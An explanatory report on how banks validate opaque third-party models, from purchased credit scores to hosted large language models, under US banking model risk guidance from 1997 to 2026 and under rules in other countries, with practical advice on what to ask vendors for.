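# Validating opaque third-party AI models under banking model risk rules

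## What it means to validate a model the bank cannot see into

Model validation is how a bank checks whether a model performs as expected for the bank's use. Banks use models to approve loans, flag fraud, value securities and calculate capital, and they buy many of these models from other firms, which often keep the formula, code or data secret. Bank supervisors have tolerated this secrecy for decades but have still expected banks to validate the models.

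Suppose a bank turns down an application for a $15,000 car loan. Its lending system weighed the applicant's income, the deposit on the car and a credit score of 598, which the bank bought from an outside firm. The bank's staff know roughly what goes into the score (payment history, debts and the age of the accounts), but none of them has seen the formula. The bank still has to show that the score separates good borrowers from bad ones among its own car loan applicants.

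### The vocabulary

The score is a model under US supervisors' current definition. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. This includes a formula that converts a credit file into a three-digit number, but not a spreadsheet that adds up an applicant's monthly debts.

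Model risk is the potential for adverse financial consequences from decisions based on a model's output. For example, if a credit score understates borrowers' risk, the bank lends to people who default. A sound model can carry the same risk if the bank misuses it, for instance by applying a score built on credit card holders' data to farm loans. How much this risk matters depends on the model's materiality, which the agencies judge by its purpose and how much business decisions depend on its output. A score is material if the bank uses it to decide every car loan, but probably not if the bank uses it only to sort a mailing list.

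Validation is the evaluation of whether a model performs as expected, and of its reliability and limits. It has three parts.

- **Conceptual soundness** concerns the model's design, assumptions, data and developmental testing. A validator might ask why the developer marks borrowers down for recent credit applications, and whether the borrowers in the development data resemble the bank's own.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares outputs with what later happened. If the bank expected 4% of borrowers with a given score to default within a year and 9% did, the score has a problem or the bank has misread it.
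- **Ongoing monitoring** repeats such checks after approval, for example when the bank starts lending through car dealers and a different sort of applicant arrives.

Effective challenge is critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. For example, a validator might find that the car loan score fails for self-employed applicants and stop the lending department from using it on them. With a vendor model (one that another firm built, such as this score), the validator can move the cut-off, restrict the model's use or demand a second opinion, but can rarely make the vendor rewrite the formula.

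### Secrecy, complexity and remoteness

People call all such products black boxes, but the term covers three obstacles with different remedies. Secrecy means the vendor knows the formula but withholds it. Complexity means the formula is open to inspection, but nobody can work out from it why the model gave a particular answer. Remoteness means the model runs on the vendor's computers, where the vendor can change it.

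Disclosing how a model works removes the secrecy but does little to make a complex model easier to understand. Even if a model is simple and fully disclosed, a bank that accesses it remotely may not know whether the version it tested in March is the one that produced its results in June.

The mix of these obstacles varies among the products that banks buy. A frontier large language model (LLM), shown in the last row below, is one of the most capable neural networks that generate text. Its weights are the internal numbers set by training.

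| Product | Secrecy | Complexity | Remoteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased credit score | High: the vendor keeps the weights of the formula | Low to moderate: a traditional scorecard adds up points | Moderate: a credit bureau usually computes the score, but changes tend to arrive as new named versions |
| Purchased fraud model | High: the vendor guards its method from competitors and from fraudsters | Often high, where the vendor uses machine learning | Varies: some banks install the model, others send transactions out and get a score back |
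| Frontier LLM from a closed developer | High: the developer withholds the weights and most details of the training data | Very high: the developer itself cannot fully explain a given answer | High: the bank sends text to the developer's servers, and the developer can update or retire the model |

Some developers publish the weights of their language models. If a bank runs such a model on its own machines, the model is no longer remote and much of the secrecy is gone, but the training data usually remains secret and the model is just as complex. Unlike the other two products, an LLM returns text rather than a quantitative estimate. The agencies also left generative AI out of the 2026 guidance.

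Vendors benefit when people confuse secrecy with complexity. Google, which sells AI services to banks, has argued that disclosing proprietary details such as model code is "unnecessary and unhelpful" in judging whether a model's documentation suffices. The argument has some merit for a large neural network, because the code describes how the model calculates but reveals little about how it will treat a given customer. It is weak for a scorecard, because a validator who could see the points would learn at once which facts about a borrower count and how much.

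When a model's code sits on a vendor's server, the bank also loses control over who can change it. In the 2011 guidance, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC, 2024) also published for the banks it supervises, supervisors told banks to make sure that only approved parties could alter a model's code and to log every change. With a hosted model, the vendor decides who is approved, so the bank has to rely on its contract and on assurances about the vendor's controls, such as a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant attests to them.

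### How supervisors answered secrecy

The early guidance dealt almost entirely with secrecy. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, sent their chief executives a bulletin on scoring models, including fraud detection scores. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) told managers to understand these models thoroughly, use them only for their intended purpose and revalidate them regularly. OCC examiners had found banks applying scores to products, applicants and regions for which nobody had developed them. When it announced the bulletin, the OCC advised banks to evaluate purchased models carefully, as they would their own. The main text of the bulletin did not explain how a manager could thoroughly understand a formula that the vendor would not show.

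Three years later, the OCC's *Model Validation* (2000) took up that difficulty. It said that banks using vendor models trade transparency for convenience, and it accepted that vendors would not reveal proprietary information. Banks were still to require an explanation of how the vendor had built and validated the product. The OCC also rejected the common excuse that a vendor's software needed no checking because it had "met the market test". It reported that banks that applied good validation procedures to vendor models often found material processing errors. It gave no counts or cases, so readers have to take the word of an agency whose examiners see inside many banks.

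In the same bulletin, the OCC suggested three ways to check a model's mathematics and code. The first two are to build an identical model and see whether the results agree, or to have a specialist proofread the code line by line. Both require the formula, so a validator can't use them when it is secret. The third is to compare the model with a second, well-validated one. The OCC acknowledged a weakness in this method. The two models will nearly always differ a little in inputs and theory, so unless the gap in results is glaring, the validator must judge whether it points to an error.

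The problem had meanwhile become international. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of national supervisors that sets common standards, published its Basel II capital framework in 2004. The framework's internal ratings-based (IRB) approach lets a bank, with its supervisor's approval, calculate the capital it must hold from its own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default and, in some cases, how much it would lose if they did. A model that underestimates risk therefore lowers that requirement, so supervisors have a strong reason to want to know how the model works.

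The Basel Committee wrote that a vendor's claim to proprietary technology "is not a justification for exemption from documentation" or from any other requirement for rating systems, and that "the burden is on the model's vendor and the bank to satisfy supervisors." National regulators adopted the wording in their own rules. The Central Bank of Bahrain (CBB) had it in its rulebook by April 2008, with its own name in place of "supervisors". The clause remains unchanged in the Committee's *IRB approach*, the chapter of the current Basel Framework that sets minimum requirements.

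Read literally, the rule required more than many banks could supply. A bank that uses a statistical model for its ratings must document the model's theory, assumptions, mathematical and empirical basis, and data sources. It must also establish a rigorous validation process, including tests on borrowers and periods outside the development data, and indicate the circumstances in which the model does not work well. A bank using a score with a secret formula could perhaps run the tests, but it could not document the mathematics.

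A subgroup of the Basel Committee answered banks' questions about what was expected of them in a 2006 newsletter, *Use of Vendor Products in the Basel II IRB Framework*. A bank could still use a product if the vendor kept parts of it secret, but the less the bank knew about how the vendor had developed it, the more the bank had to rely on other evidence. If a vendor withheld the statistical weights, the bank could benchmark the results against those of an internal model or outside reference data, or compare the vendor's estimates with what happened in its own portfolio. If a vendor withheld its database, the bank could negotiate access to a sample of the exposures in it, enough to check their dates, types and geographic spread.

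In return, the subgroup required the bank to document the product's role, understand the product thoroughly, show that it suited the bank's own borrowers, and review its performance at least once a year. If an external score was based on a short run of data and a definition of default other than Basel's, the bank had to show suitability by producing estimates that met the Basel definition over a longer period. All of this work had to be more rigorous for products that mattered more to the bank's estimates.

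The duty to understand a model is the hardest to meet when the vendor keeps parts of it secret. The subgroup listed a full understanding of the "effect and significance" of the proprietary elements as one way for a bank to meet this duty. A validator who can vary an input and watch the output will learn a good deal about the effect of a hidden weight, but won't know why the vendor chose that weight, or whether its data supported the choice, unless the vendor explains. The subgroup therefore expected banks to obtain descriptions of the key parameters, reports on the vendor's own validation, and an explanation of what had changed with each new release. It wrote that perhaps the most critical expectation was the ability to test the model on the bank's own portfolio.

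Some in the industry had instead asked supervisors to set minimum disclosures for vendors or accredit their products. The subgroup thought neither was "feasible or necessary". The Basel Committee has since included the substance of the newsletter in its consolidated guidelines in *Credit risk* (2026), though the four principles now say what banks "should" do, where the 2006 text said "must".

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the OCC extended the idea beyond capital models. Their joint guidance of April 2011, known by its Federal Reserve number as SR 11-7, covered models of every kind, from business strategy to financial reporting. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), stated that validation applied equally to models a bank had built and models it had bought. The attachment, which the OCC (2011) issued with its own bulletin, said that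 before choosing a product, a bank should require developmental evidence explaining its components, design and intended use, along with test results and a clear statement of the model's limitations and where its use might be problematic.

The agencies wrote that a bank might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking when the vendor withheld code and implementation details. In sensitivity analysis, the validator changes inputs slightly and checks that the output moves by a plausible amount. The car lender might take a real credit file, raise the card balances from 30% to 35% of the limits and see whether the score drops by a few points or by eighty. The agencies also expected the bank to obtain information about any data the vendor supplied, assess how well they represented the bank's own situation, and keep comparing the model's output with the bank's own results. The bank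 also needed a plan in case the vendor closed, ended the contract or stopped supporting the product.

The agencies pointed out that a benchmark is itself only another prediction, so a disagreement doesn't prove the vendor's model is wrong, and a close match can give "a false degree of comfort". Two scoring models trained on similar credit files may well make the same errors. Where a bank could not use a key tool such as sensitivity analysis at all, it was to pay more attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use the model, and to inform senior management fully of them.

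### The bank validates its own use

The 2011 attachment states the principle behind all of these texts: "Banks are expected to validate their own use of vendor products." This means validating the score as the bank applies it to its own borrowers, with its own cut-off. *Vendor models for credit risk measurement and management* (2010), a working paper from a Basel Committee research group, applies the same principle to supervisors, who need to assess the use of a model "as opposed to the model itself".

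Drawing the line there makes sense because a vendor can test its score on millions of files from many lenders but does not know how one bank's car loans will turn out. The misuses that OCC examiners found in 1997 were also errors in how scores were applied, which inspecting the formula would not have caught. For generic bureau scores, the OCC (2006) prescribed only a continuing comparison of forecast and actual results on the bank's portfolio, in slides for a February 2006 workshop.

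The Basel II clause had placed the burden on the vendor and the bank together, but in the newsletter the Basel Committee gave the bank using a product the final responsibility for deciding whether it was appropriate. The drawback is that hundreds of banks may test the same score separately, each with less information than an official accreditor could have demanded. Under accreditation, each bank would still have had to check its own use, but the accreditor might have settled, once for all of them, the questions about design and development data that no single customer has the leverage to get answered.

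The arrangement also depends on conditions that supervisors could largely take for granted in 2006 and 2011. A credit score makes a prediction that can be checked against later events, it responds to a limited set of inputs that a validator can vary, and it tends to stay the same until the vendor announces a new version. When a language model drafts replies to customer complaints, there is no default rate to check its output against. Its input can be any text a customer might write, and the developer may change the model after the bank has tested it.

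## Deciding which rules apply and how much validation is due

Before a bank tests a purchased product, it has to work out which supervisory texts cover it and how much work they call for. In the United States the answer changed on 17 April 2026, when the federal banking agencies issued their new guidance. A bank can now settle the matter by asking four questions in order:

1. Is the product a model, as the agencies define one?
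2. Is it generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions such as sending a payment?
3. How material is it to this bank?
4. Which supervisor has authority over the bank, and what does that supervisor look for?

The first two come first because either can put a product outside the April guidance. The last two still matter for such a product, since the bank remains responsible for whatever the product does.

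### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) superseded the 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (Bulletin 2026-13, 2026) introduced the same guidance and also withdrew the OCC's handbook booklet for examiners and its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The agencies issued no new text specific to credit scoring or money laundering models, so both now fall under the general principles.

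The new principles are much less specific. The law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the agencies dropped detailed duties for boards, annual policy reviews and a list of internal audit tasks. Davis Polk, another law firm, writes that the 2011 guidance was widely seen as too prescriptive yet unclear in key areas. Both firms advise banks, so their accounts largely reflect the industry's view of the old guidance.

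The agencies also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". If a bank never benchmarked its purchased credit score, an examiner cannot fault it merely for departing from the guidance. But the agencies added in a footnote that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The footnote applies if the bank keeps lending billions of dollars on the score even though its own records show that high scorers default as often as low scorers.

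In practice, this shifts examiners' attention from the missing procedure to the harm its absence might cause. It also weakens the bank's own validators, who can no longer tell the lending department that examiners will criticise the bank just for skipping a test. The change has opponents. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

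### Is it a model?

The 2011 definition of a model covered any quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to produce quantitative estimates. In 2026 the agencies added "complex" and removed "mathematical". They also excluded simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, lists the narrower definition first among the key changes.

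A purchased credit score is still clearly a model, but fraud products are harder to classify. A vendor's system that returns "approve", "review" or "decline" for each card payment meets the definition if it estimates the probability of fraud and then applies a cut-off, but not if it works from a fixed list of rules, such as declining any foreign payment above $2,000 from a new device. Many commercial products do both.

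The bank may be unable to tell a statistical model from a rule by trying a few payments, because a model with a cut-off can give the same answers as a rule. The vendor's secrecy therefore makes it harder even to decide whether the guidance applies. The bank has to ask the vendor, and it is prudent to treat the product as a model until the vendor gives a clear answer. The agencies also give no test of complexity, so a bank could classify a troublesome product as something other than a model and leave it out of its inventory.

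### Is it generative or agentic?

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving" (footnote 3). They add that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover. Other kinds of AI stay in scope, so a neural network that scores card payments for fraud is subject to the same guidance as a traditional scorecard.

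The exclusion depends on the kind of technology, and the agencies did not define either term. This produces some odd results. A bank could have an LLM read a loan application and return a default risk from 1 to 100. The output is a number, just like a credit score, but a generative model produced it, so on the plain wording of the footnote it falls outside. (Whether LLMs count as models at all is a separate dispute.)

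Even when an LLM is out of scope, its output can matter to the validation of a model that uses it. If the LLM extracts an applicant's income from bank statements and passes the figure to a scorecard, the scorecard is still in scope. The agencies count the quality of a model's inputs as part of its risk, so the scorecard's validator has reason to check how often the LLM gets the income wrong.

The agencies said in April that they planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management and on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It is unclear whether they have. Neither the executive summary of the OCC's framework for examiners, published in November, nor Reuters' report on that framework mentions such a request, which suggests, but does not prove, that the agencies had not issued one by then.

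### How material is it?

For a product that is in scope, the agencies treat overall model risk as inherent risk considered in light of materiality. Inherent risk depends on the model's complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. Materiality combines the model's purpose with its exposure, the agencies' term for how much business decisions depend on the output. A bank can measure exposure by, for example, the size of the portfolio affected. Purpose matters because the agencies generally regard models that manage financial risk or help meet regulatory requirements as riskier than others.

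A bank with $6 billion of car loans might use a purchased score on every application. The score is material even if its formula is simple, because exposure is high and the bank uses it to control credit losses. The same bank may buy a far more complex model to forecast next week's call-centre volume. That model has higher inherent risk, but a bad forecast leads to longer phone waits, not loan losses.

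If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may need only to record the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Watching for those conditions is easy to neglect with a purchased product. For example, a score bought to choose which customers receive an advertisement becomes material when the marketing team starts using it to set credit limits, and the vendor probably won't know that its use has changed.

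The agencies set no tiers or cut-offs, so each bank sets its own. A bank may not know enough about a vendor model to judge its inherent risk, and it would be a mistake to record an unknown risk as low. The bank may also use one vendor's score for cards, car loans and overdrafts, with a separate inventory entry for each use. The agencies recommend assessing risk in aggregate as well as model by model, because a shared data source or method can make several models fail together.

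How rigorously and how often a bank validates a model depends on the model's materiality. Banks generally validate a model before first using it. When an urgent business need prevents that, the agencies consider it sound practice to look harder at the model's limitations, tell the people affected and set controls, such as a cap on the model's use or closer monitoring. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require annual model validation, and it repeated this in a footnote to the April bulletin.

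The agencies also consider a bank's size, and expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. They generally leave smaller banks to their own risk management, except where a bank has significant exposure to model risk because its models are many and complex or because it has moved beyond traditional community banking. The OCC's bulletin describes the guidance as applicable to all community banks, subject to these limitations. The guidance can therefore be relevant to a bank below the threshold, for instance one that lends nationally through an app that relies on a dozen purchased models.

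### What the agencies now ask about vendor models

Two parts of the April guidance are directly relevant to opaque products. The first concerns conceptual soundness. The agencies accept that reviewing a model's theoretical construction may matter for some models, but say interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models "may be more practical" for others. Interpretability measures estimate how much each input contributed to an output. Sensitivity analysis can produce some of these estimates.

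In 2011 the agencies presented such methods as ones a bank might have to rely on when a vendor withheld its code. Now they are an ordinary option for any model. That helps a bank with a complex fraud model whose theory nobody could usefully review. It is less clearly right for a simple scorecard, whose theory would be practical to review if the vendor disclosed it.

The second part is the section on vendor products, which Sullivan & Cromwell describe as streamlined. The table compares it with the 2011 text.

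| Point | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the general principles apply? | Yes, though the process may be somewhat modified | Yes, even if the vendor withholds code, data or methodology |
| Choosing a product | Banks should have appropriate processes for selecting vendor models | Not addressed |
| Evidence from the vendor | Banks should require developmental evidence; vendors should provide test results and state limitations | Sound practice includes understanding the model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance; no list of documents |
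| Substitutes for hidden code | More reliance on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking | None named in the vendor section; the general options above are available |
| Who validates | Banks validate their own use | Internal or outside parties validate the product |
| Vendor's own monitoring | Banks should expect vendors to monitor performance and disclose the results | Not addressed |
| Bank's monitoring | Ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis using the bank's own outcomes | Ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis of whether the model is accurate, fit for purpose and reliable |
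| Customisation | Document and justify the bank's choices | Document, justify and evaluate the adjustments |
| Loss of the vendor | Keep knowledge in-house and have a contingency plan | Not addressed |

The bank still has to understand the product, but the agencies no longer specify what the vendor should provide. In 2012, a bank negotiating a contract could show the vendor a federal document listing what it needed. Today the bank's lawyers have to write that list themselves, and a small bank has less federal guidance to cite when negotiating with a large vendor. The omission of exit plans matters less because they are also part of third-party risk management, which is covered by 2023 interagency guidance and is the subject of a September 2026 proposal.

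The reference to outside parties makes it easier for a bank to hire a consultant, or perhaps to use a validation that someone else has already done, but it does not let the bank rely on the vendor's word. The agencies expect a bank to properly oversee external help, and a consultant's test on national data cannot replace a test on the bank's own borrowers.

### What covers LLMs instead

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), as Bulletin 2026-54. "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's name for everything that federal law calls artificial intelligence, however capable. The OCC notes that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance applies to other forms of AI. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service.

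The OCC sorts sixteen components into six groups: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Four of them matter most for a bank with a purchased LLM.

Risk classification comes first, because it determines how strong the other controls need to be. Under the OCC's principle, controls could increase with the consequences of a failure. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, by how freely the system can act and by how closely people supervise it, and need not consider how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafting. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether a decision can be reversed, how sensitive the data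 are and whether anyone can explain the output.

On model risk, the OCC covers some of what the agencies left out in April. According to Morrison Foerster, it tells examiners that certain model risk principles may be instructive for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work to the potential consequences, how fast the system changes, its non-determinism (the same input can produce different outputs) and its reliance on third-party or continuously updated models. These features distinguish a hosted LLM from a credit score. The OCC has recognised the problem, but "may be instructive" gives validators little guidance.

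Testing and vendor risk both fall under assurance, which covers the components meant to supply evidence that controls keep working. The rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. It makes sense to group vendor risk with testing and internal audit for a hosted model, because a bank will have little evidence about the model unless the firm that runs it provides some.

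None of this binds banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC describes the framework as a resource for examiners and does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners are not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Still, the Reuters report *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) observes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. A bank that knows its examiner will use the framework's sixteen headings will probably prepare an answer to each.

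Schroeder also reports that US regulators, without waiting for the framework, had been asking banks how they use advanced AI models, what limits they place on them and how they monitor them. A bank that has documented an LLM's permitted uses, restrictions and error rate can answer all three questions.

State supervisors had acted first, on 16 September 2026, when the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS, 2026) released a guide to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms. The guide sets out questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). It also covers generative AI, which the federal guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). By November, state regulators were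 making AI oversight part of routine supervision and setting more concrete expectations for how firms document their AI use, risk management and consumer protection, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

The direction of federal policy is in dispute. In July, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). In September, a group of state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatens the financial system. They want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

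### Which supervisor has authority?

The OCC supervises national banks and federal savings associations. A state-chartered bank answers to its state and to a federal agency, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System and the FDIC otherwise. State regulators supervise 79% of US banks, according to CSBS, though many of the largest banks have national charters. The three federal agencies share the April guidance, but only the OCC has the November framework. Two banks using the same LLM for the same job may therefore have examiners with different guides.

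The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions, is less equipped to oversee AI models than the banking agencies are. In May 2025, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that financial regulators mostly oversaw AI through existing laws, guidance and risk-based examinations. Unlike the banking agencies, the NCUA had model risk guidance that was limited in scope and detail, and it had no authority to examine the technology firms that serve credit unions. The GAO recommended that the NCUA broaden its guidance, and the NCUA generally agreed. Only Congress can grant the authority to examine vendors, and the GAO had asked it to consider doing so as early as 2015.

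The second gap is more serious for an opaque product. The banking agencies can examine certain services that an outside firm performs for a bank, so an examiner may see things the vendor would never show its customer. The NCUA can only ask the credit union, which may know very little. The first gap has narrowed since the GAO reported, but only because the banking agencies have taken generative AI out of their model risk guidance.

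### Rules in other countries

If a bank operates abroad, an LLM that its US office leaves out of the model inventory may need to be included in other countries. The British and Canadian definitions of a model are broader than the American one, and the European Union regulates some uses of AI by statute.

| Jurisdiction | Vendor models | Generative AI | Date and force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Prudential Regulation Authority, SS1/23 | The bank should satisfy itself that vendor models meet its own validation standards, check the relevance of vendor data and validate its own use | Not singled out, but a model's output may be qualitative, so an LLM can qualify | In effect since May 2024 for banks with approval to use internal models for capital; supervisory expectations |
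| Canada: Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, E-23 | Covers models from outside suppliers as well as those built in-house | The definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning methods | Published September 2025, effective May 2027; a guideline for federally regulated institutions |
| Singapore: Monetary Authority of Singapore | A December 2024 information paper describes extra testing and contingency plans for third-party AI as good practice | Guidelines proposed in November 2025 cover generative AI and AI agents | The paper is not binding; the proposal allows 12 months to adapt once guidelines are final |
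| EU: AI Act and capital rules | Purchased rating models must meet the same capital requirements as internal ones | Developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to firms that build on them; AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness is high-risk | Binding law; developers' duties began in August 2025. High-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them to as late as December 2027 |

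The British text resembles the American guidance of 2011, including the principle that a bank validates its own use of a vendor's product. A UK bank with an LLM can therefore start from established expectations, although these were written mainly for quantitative models. The EU's approach differs most, because it puts duties on the developer as well as the bank. A US bank has to negotiate for documentation from an LLM developer, whereas the AI Act gives a European firm that builds its own system on a general-purpose model a legal right to some of it. The Act also exempts AI that detects financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit assessment.

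### Three cases

The first case is the car lender with the $6 billion portfolio, assumed here to be a national bank with $200 billion in assets. Its purchased credit score is a model, it is neither generative nor agentic, and the bank is far above the threshold. The score is material because the bank uses it to decide every application. The bank should therefore validate it fully before first use. This means understanding the score's design and development data as far as the vendor will explain them, comparing it with other models, analysing outcomes on the bank's own loans and continuing to monitor it. The OCC will not criticise the bank merely for missing an item in the guidance, but it could do so if the bank failed to notice mounting losses.

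The April guidance is presumed to be less relevant to a state-chartered bank with $2 billion in assets and $400 million of car loans, even if it uses the same score. One simple scorecard is unlikely to amount to the significant exposure that would reverse that presumption. Yet the small bank may depend on the score more, because car loans are 20% of its assets, compared with 3% at the large bank. Since the threshold is based on a bank's size, it doesn't reflect the potential harm, which depends on the share of the bank's business that relies on the model.

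The small bank can still learn a good deal without spending much. If its loans average $15,000, it has about 26,700 of them, and a 2% annual default rate would produce about 530 defaults a year, enough to check whether borrowers with low scores default more often than those with high scores. The bank probably does not need a challenger model or a team of statisticians. It should base the scale of the work on its own risk management needs, while considering what its state examiner and the FDIC or the Federal Reserve may ask.

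In the third case, a bank buys access to an LLM that summarises loan files for its underwriters. The April guidance does not apply, whatever the bank's size. A national bank can use the OCC's November framework to anticipate its examiner's questions, and a state-chartered bank can use the state guide. Under the OCC's approach, the tier depends on how the bank uses the summary. If an underwriter reads the whole file and uses the summary only to locate information in it, she has a good chance of catching an error, and light testing may be enough.

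If a loan officer reads only the LLM's summary, she knows only what the summary includes about the borrower. If it omits an $80,000 second mortgage and she approves the loan, the bank may not notice until the borrower stops paying, and it cannot easily get the money back. Her signature counts as human review on paper, but she could not have seen the mistake from the summary alone. The bank should put this use of the LLM in the same tier as the credit decision it supports, and test the summaries about as thoroughly as it would test a score that had the same influence on the decision.

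## Getting documents and test access from the vendor

Some model risk professionals are concerned about what the rewritten vendor guidance means for banks that rely heavily on outside models, according to the consultancy Charles River Associates (2026).

Two older checklists are still good starting points for a bank that now has to write its own list of requests. They are the model risk booklet for examiners that the OCC withdrew in April and the examination procedures that the FDIC issued in October 2025. The FDIC has since rescinded the 2017 letter that those procedures cite, but the questions in them are as useful as before.

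### What to ask for

A bank should ask the vendor for documents and test access before signing, because afterward it has less to bargain with and replacing the product may be expensive. The trade association ProSight, in its *Model Risk Framework for Medium-Sized and Small Banks* (2025), advises model risk staff to meet the business team before the vendor demonstrates its product, and to write down what the model must do. In ProSight's *Mind the Model Gaps*, Jessica Jiang, who runs model risk at Texas Capital Bank, says she can't approve a model if the vendor doesn't give her enough to assess it.

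The table lists seven requests, based largely on the two checklists.

| Request | Why a validator wants it | What the bank can do if the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | To see whether the vendor designed the product for this kind of customer and decision | Read the user manual and sales material, and allow only the uses the bank has tested |
| Development data and dates | To compare the vendor's borrowers, regions and years with the bank's own | Test on the bank's past cases, including any from bad years, and record untested conditions as a limitation |
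| Input list | To find inputs that are unreliable, unlawful to use or missing from the bank's records | Change the inputs it controls one at a time and watch the output |
| Performance by segment | To find groups for which the model fails although its average looks good | Calculate the same figures from its own outcomes, if it has enough of them |
| Known limits | To learn where the vendor has already seen the product fail | Try rare and extreme cases, and ask other customers |
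| Change history | To check that the evidence is about the version the bank will use | Record the version and rerun a fixed set of cases |
| Vendor's own validation report | To see what someone other than the developer checked, and what they found | Ask for a redacted copy or a supervised reading, or hire a validator whom the vendor will trust with the details |

Some refusals are more serious than others. If a vendor withholds its list of inputs, a validator can recover part of it by experiment, but she can't recover the development data that way. Suppose the vendor built a car loan score on borrowers from 2013 to 2019, years without a recession, and the bank's own records start in 2022. She may find that the score works well, but she can't test how it would rank borrowers when unemployment doubles. If the vendor had disclosed the dates of its data, she would at least have known that nobody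 had tested this.

FDIC examiners may ask about data choices that most vendors' brochures don't cover, such as which records the developer excluded and why, how it treated missing values and outliers, and whether any input is a proxy for something else. These choices can matter as much as the formula. For example, if the developer dropped every borrower whose lender had rewritten the loan, it removed many people who were in trouble, and the score will probably look more accurate than it is.

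A small bank also cannot easily replace the vendor's figures by segment. Say the score predicts that 4% of self-employed borrowers will default, and the true rate is 9%. A bank with 500 such borrowers would expect 20 defaults and see about 45, a large enough gap to reveal the error. A bank with 60 would expect two or three and see about five. Even if the score were right, five or more defaults would occur about 9% of the time, so the small bank couldn't tell whether the score was wrong or the result was chance. The vendor may have thousands of these borrowers in its files, and could settle the question with one line in a report comparing their predicted and actual default rates.

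The OCC told examiners that vendors' validation reports "should not be taken at face value" and that bank managers should understand any limits on what the validator could see of the processes and code. A report is stronger evidence if the validator saw the code and chose their own test data than if they only reviewed the vendor's slides. The bank should also ask who paid for the validation and which version of the model it covered. A vendor may offer a SOC 2 report instead, but that covers the vendor's controls, not how well the model predicts.

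Besides documents, the bank needs to run its own test cases, but the product's design can prevent this. For example, if a credit bureau calculates a score from its own files, a validator can't alter a file for sensitivity analysis unless the vendor provides a simulator or agrees to score invented borrowers.

The price per score also matters. To move each of 20 inputs once up and once down for 500 applicants, the validator needs 20,500 scores, including the 500 originals. That costs $2,050 at 10 cents a score and $41,000 at $2. A bank can avoid arguing with the vendor over this cost later by negotiating a testing allowance when it buys the model.

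### The stress-test dispute

In the early 2010s, the Federal Reserve learned how little some banks could get from model vendors. Each year it required the largest banks to estimate what they would lose in a severe recession and whether they would have enough capital left. If it objected to a bank's capital plan, it could stop the bank from paying out more to shareholders. Banks made some of these estimates with purchased models.

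In its 2013 paper *Capital Planning at Large Bank Holding Companies*, the Federal Reserve called for robust, independent review and validation of the models behind capital plans. FedFin, a policy analysis firm, told clients that using external models without refining, validating and adjusting them now counted as a "weak practice".

The following year, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Fed orders banks to break open black boxes* that the Federal Reserve was pushing banks to validate vendor models properly before the 2015 tests, which were to start that October. Banks complained that vendors would not give them the information they needed, and some feared having to use unvalidated models. Becker wrote in *Black box blues* that the vendors were refusing "to a greater or lesser extent", and that the dispute had until then stayed private.

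The row broke out over stress tests because those models are hard to check against real outcomes. A bank can check a credit score against thousands of ordinary defaults every year, even if the vendor hides how the score works. Severe recessions are rare, so the validator of a stress-test model depends much more on knowing how the vendor built it. The Federal Reserve acknowledged in its later guidance on capital planning, SR 15-18, that back-testing may be difficult because so few stressed outcomes exist.

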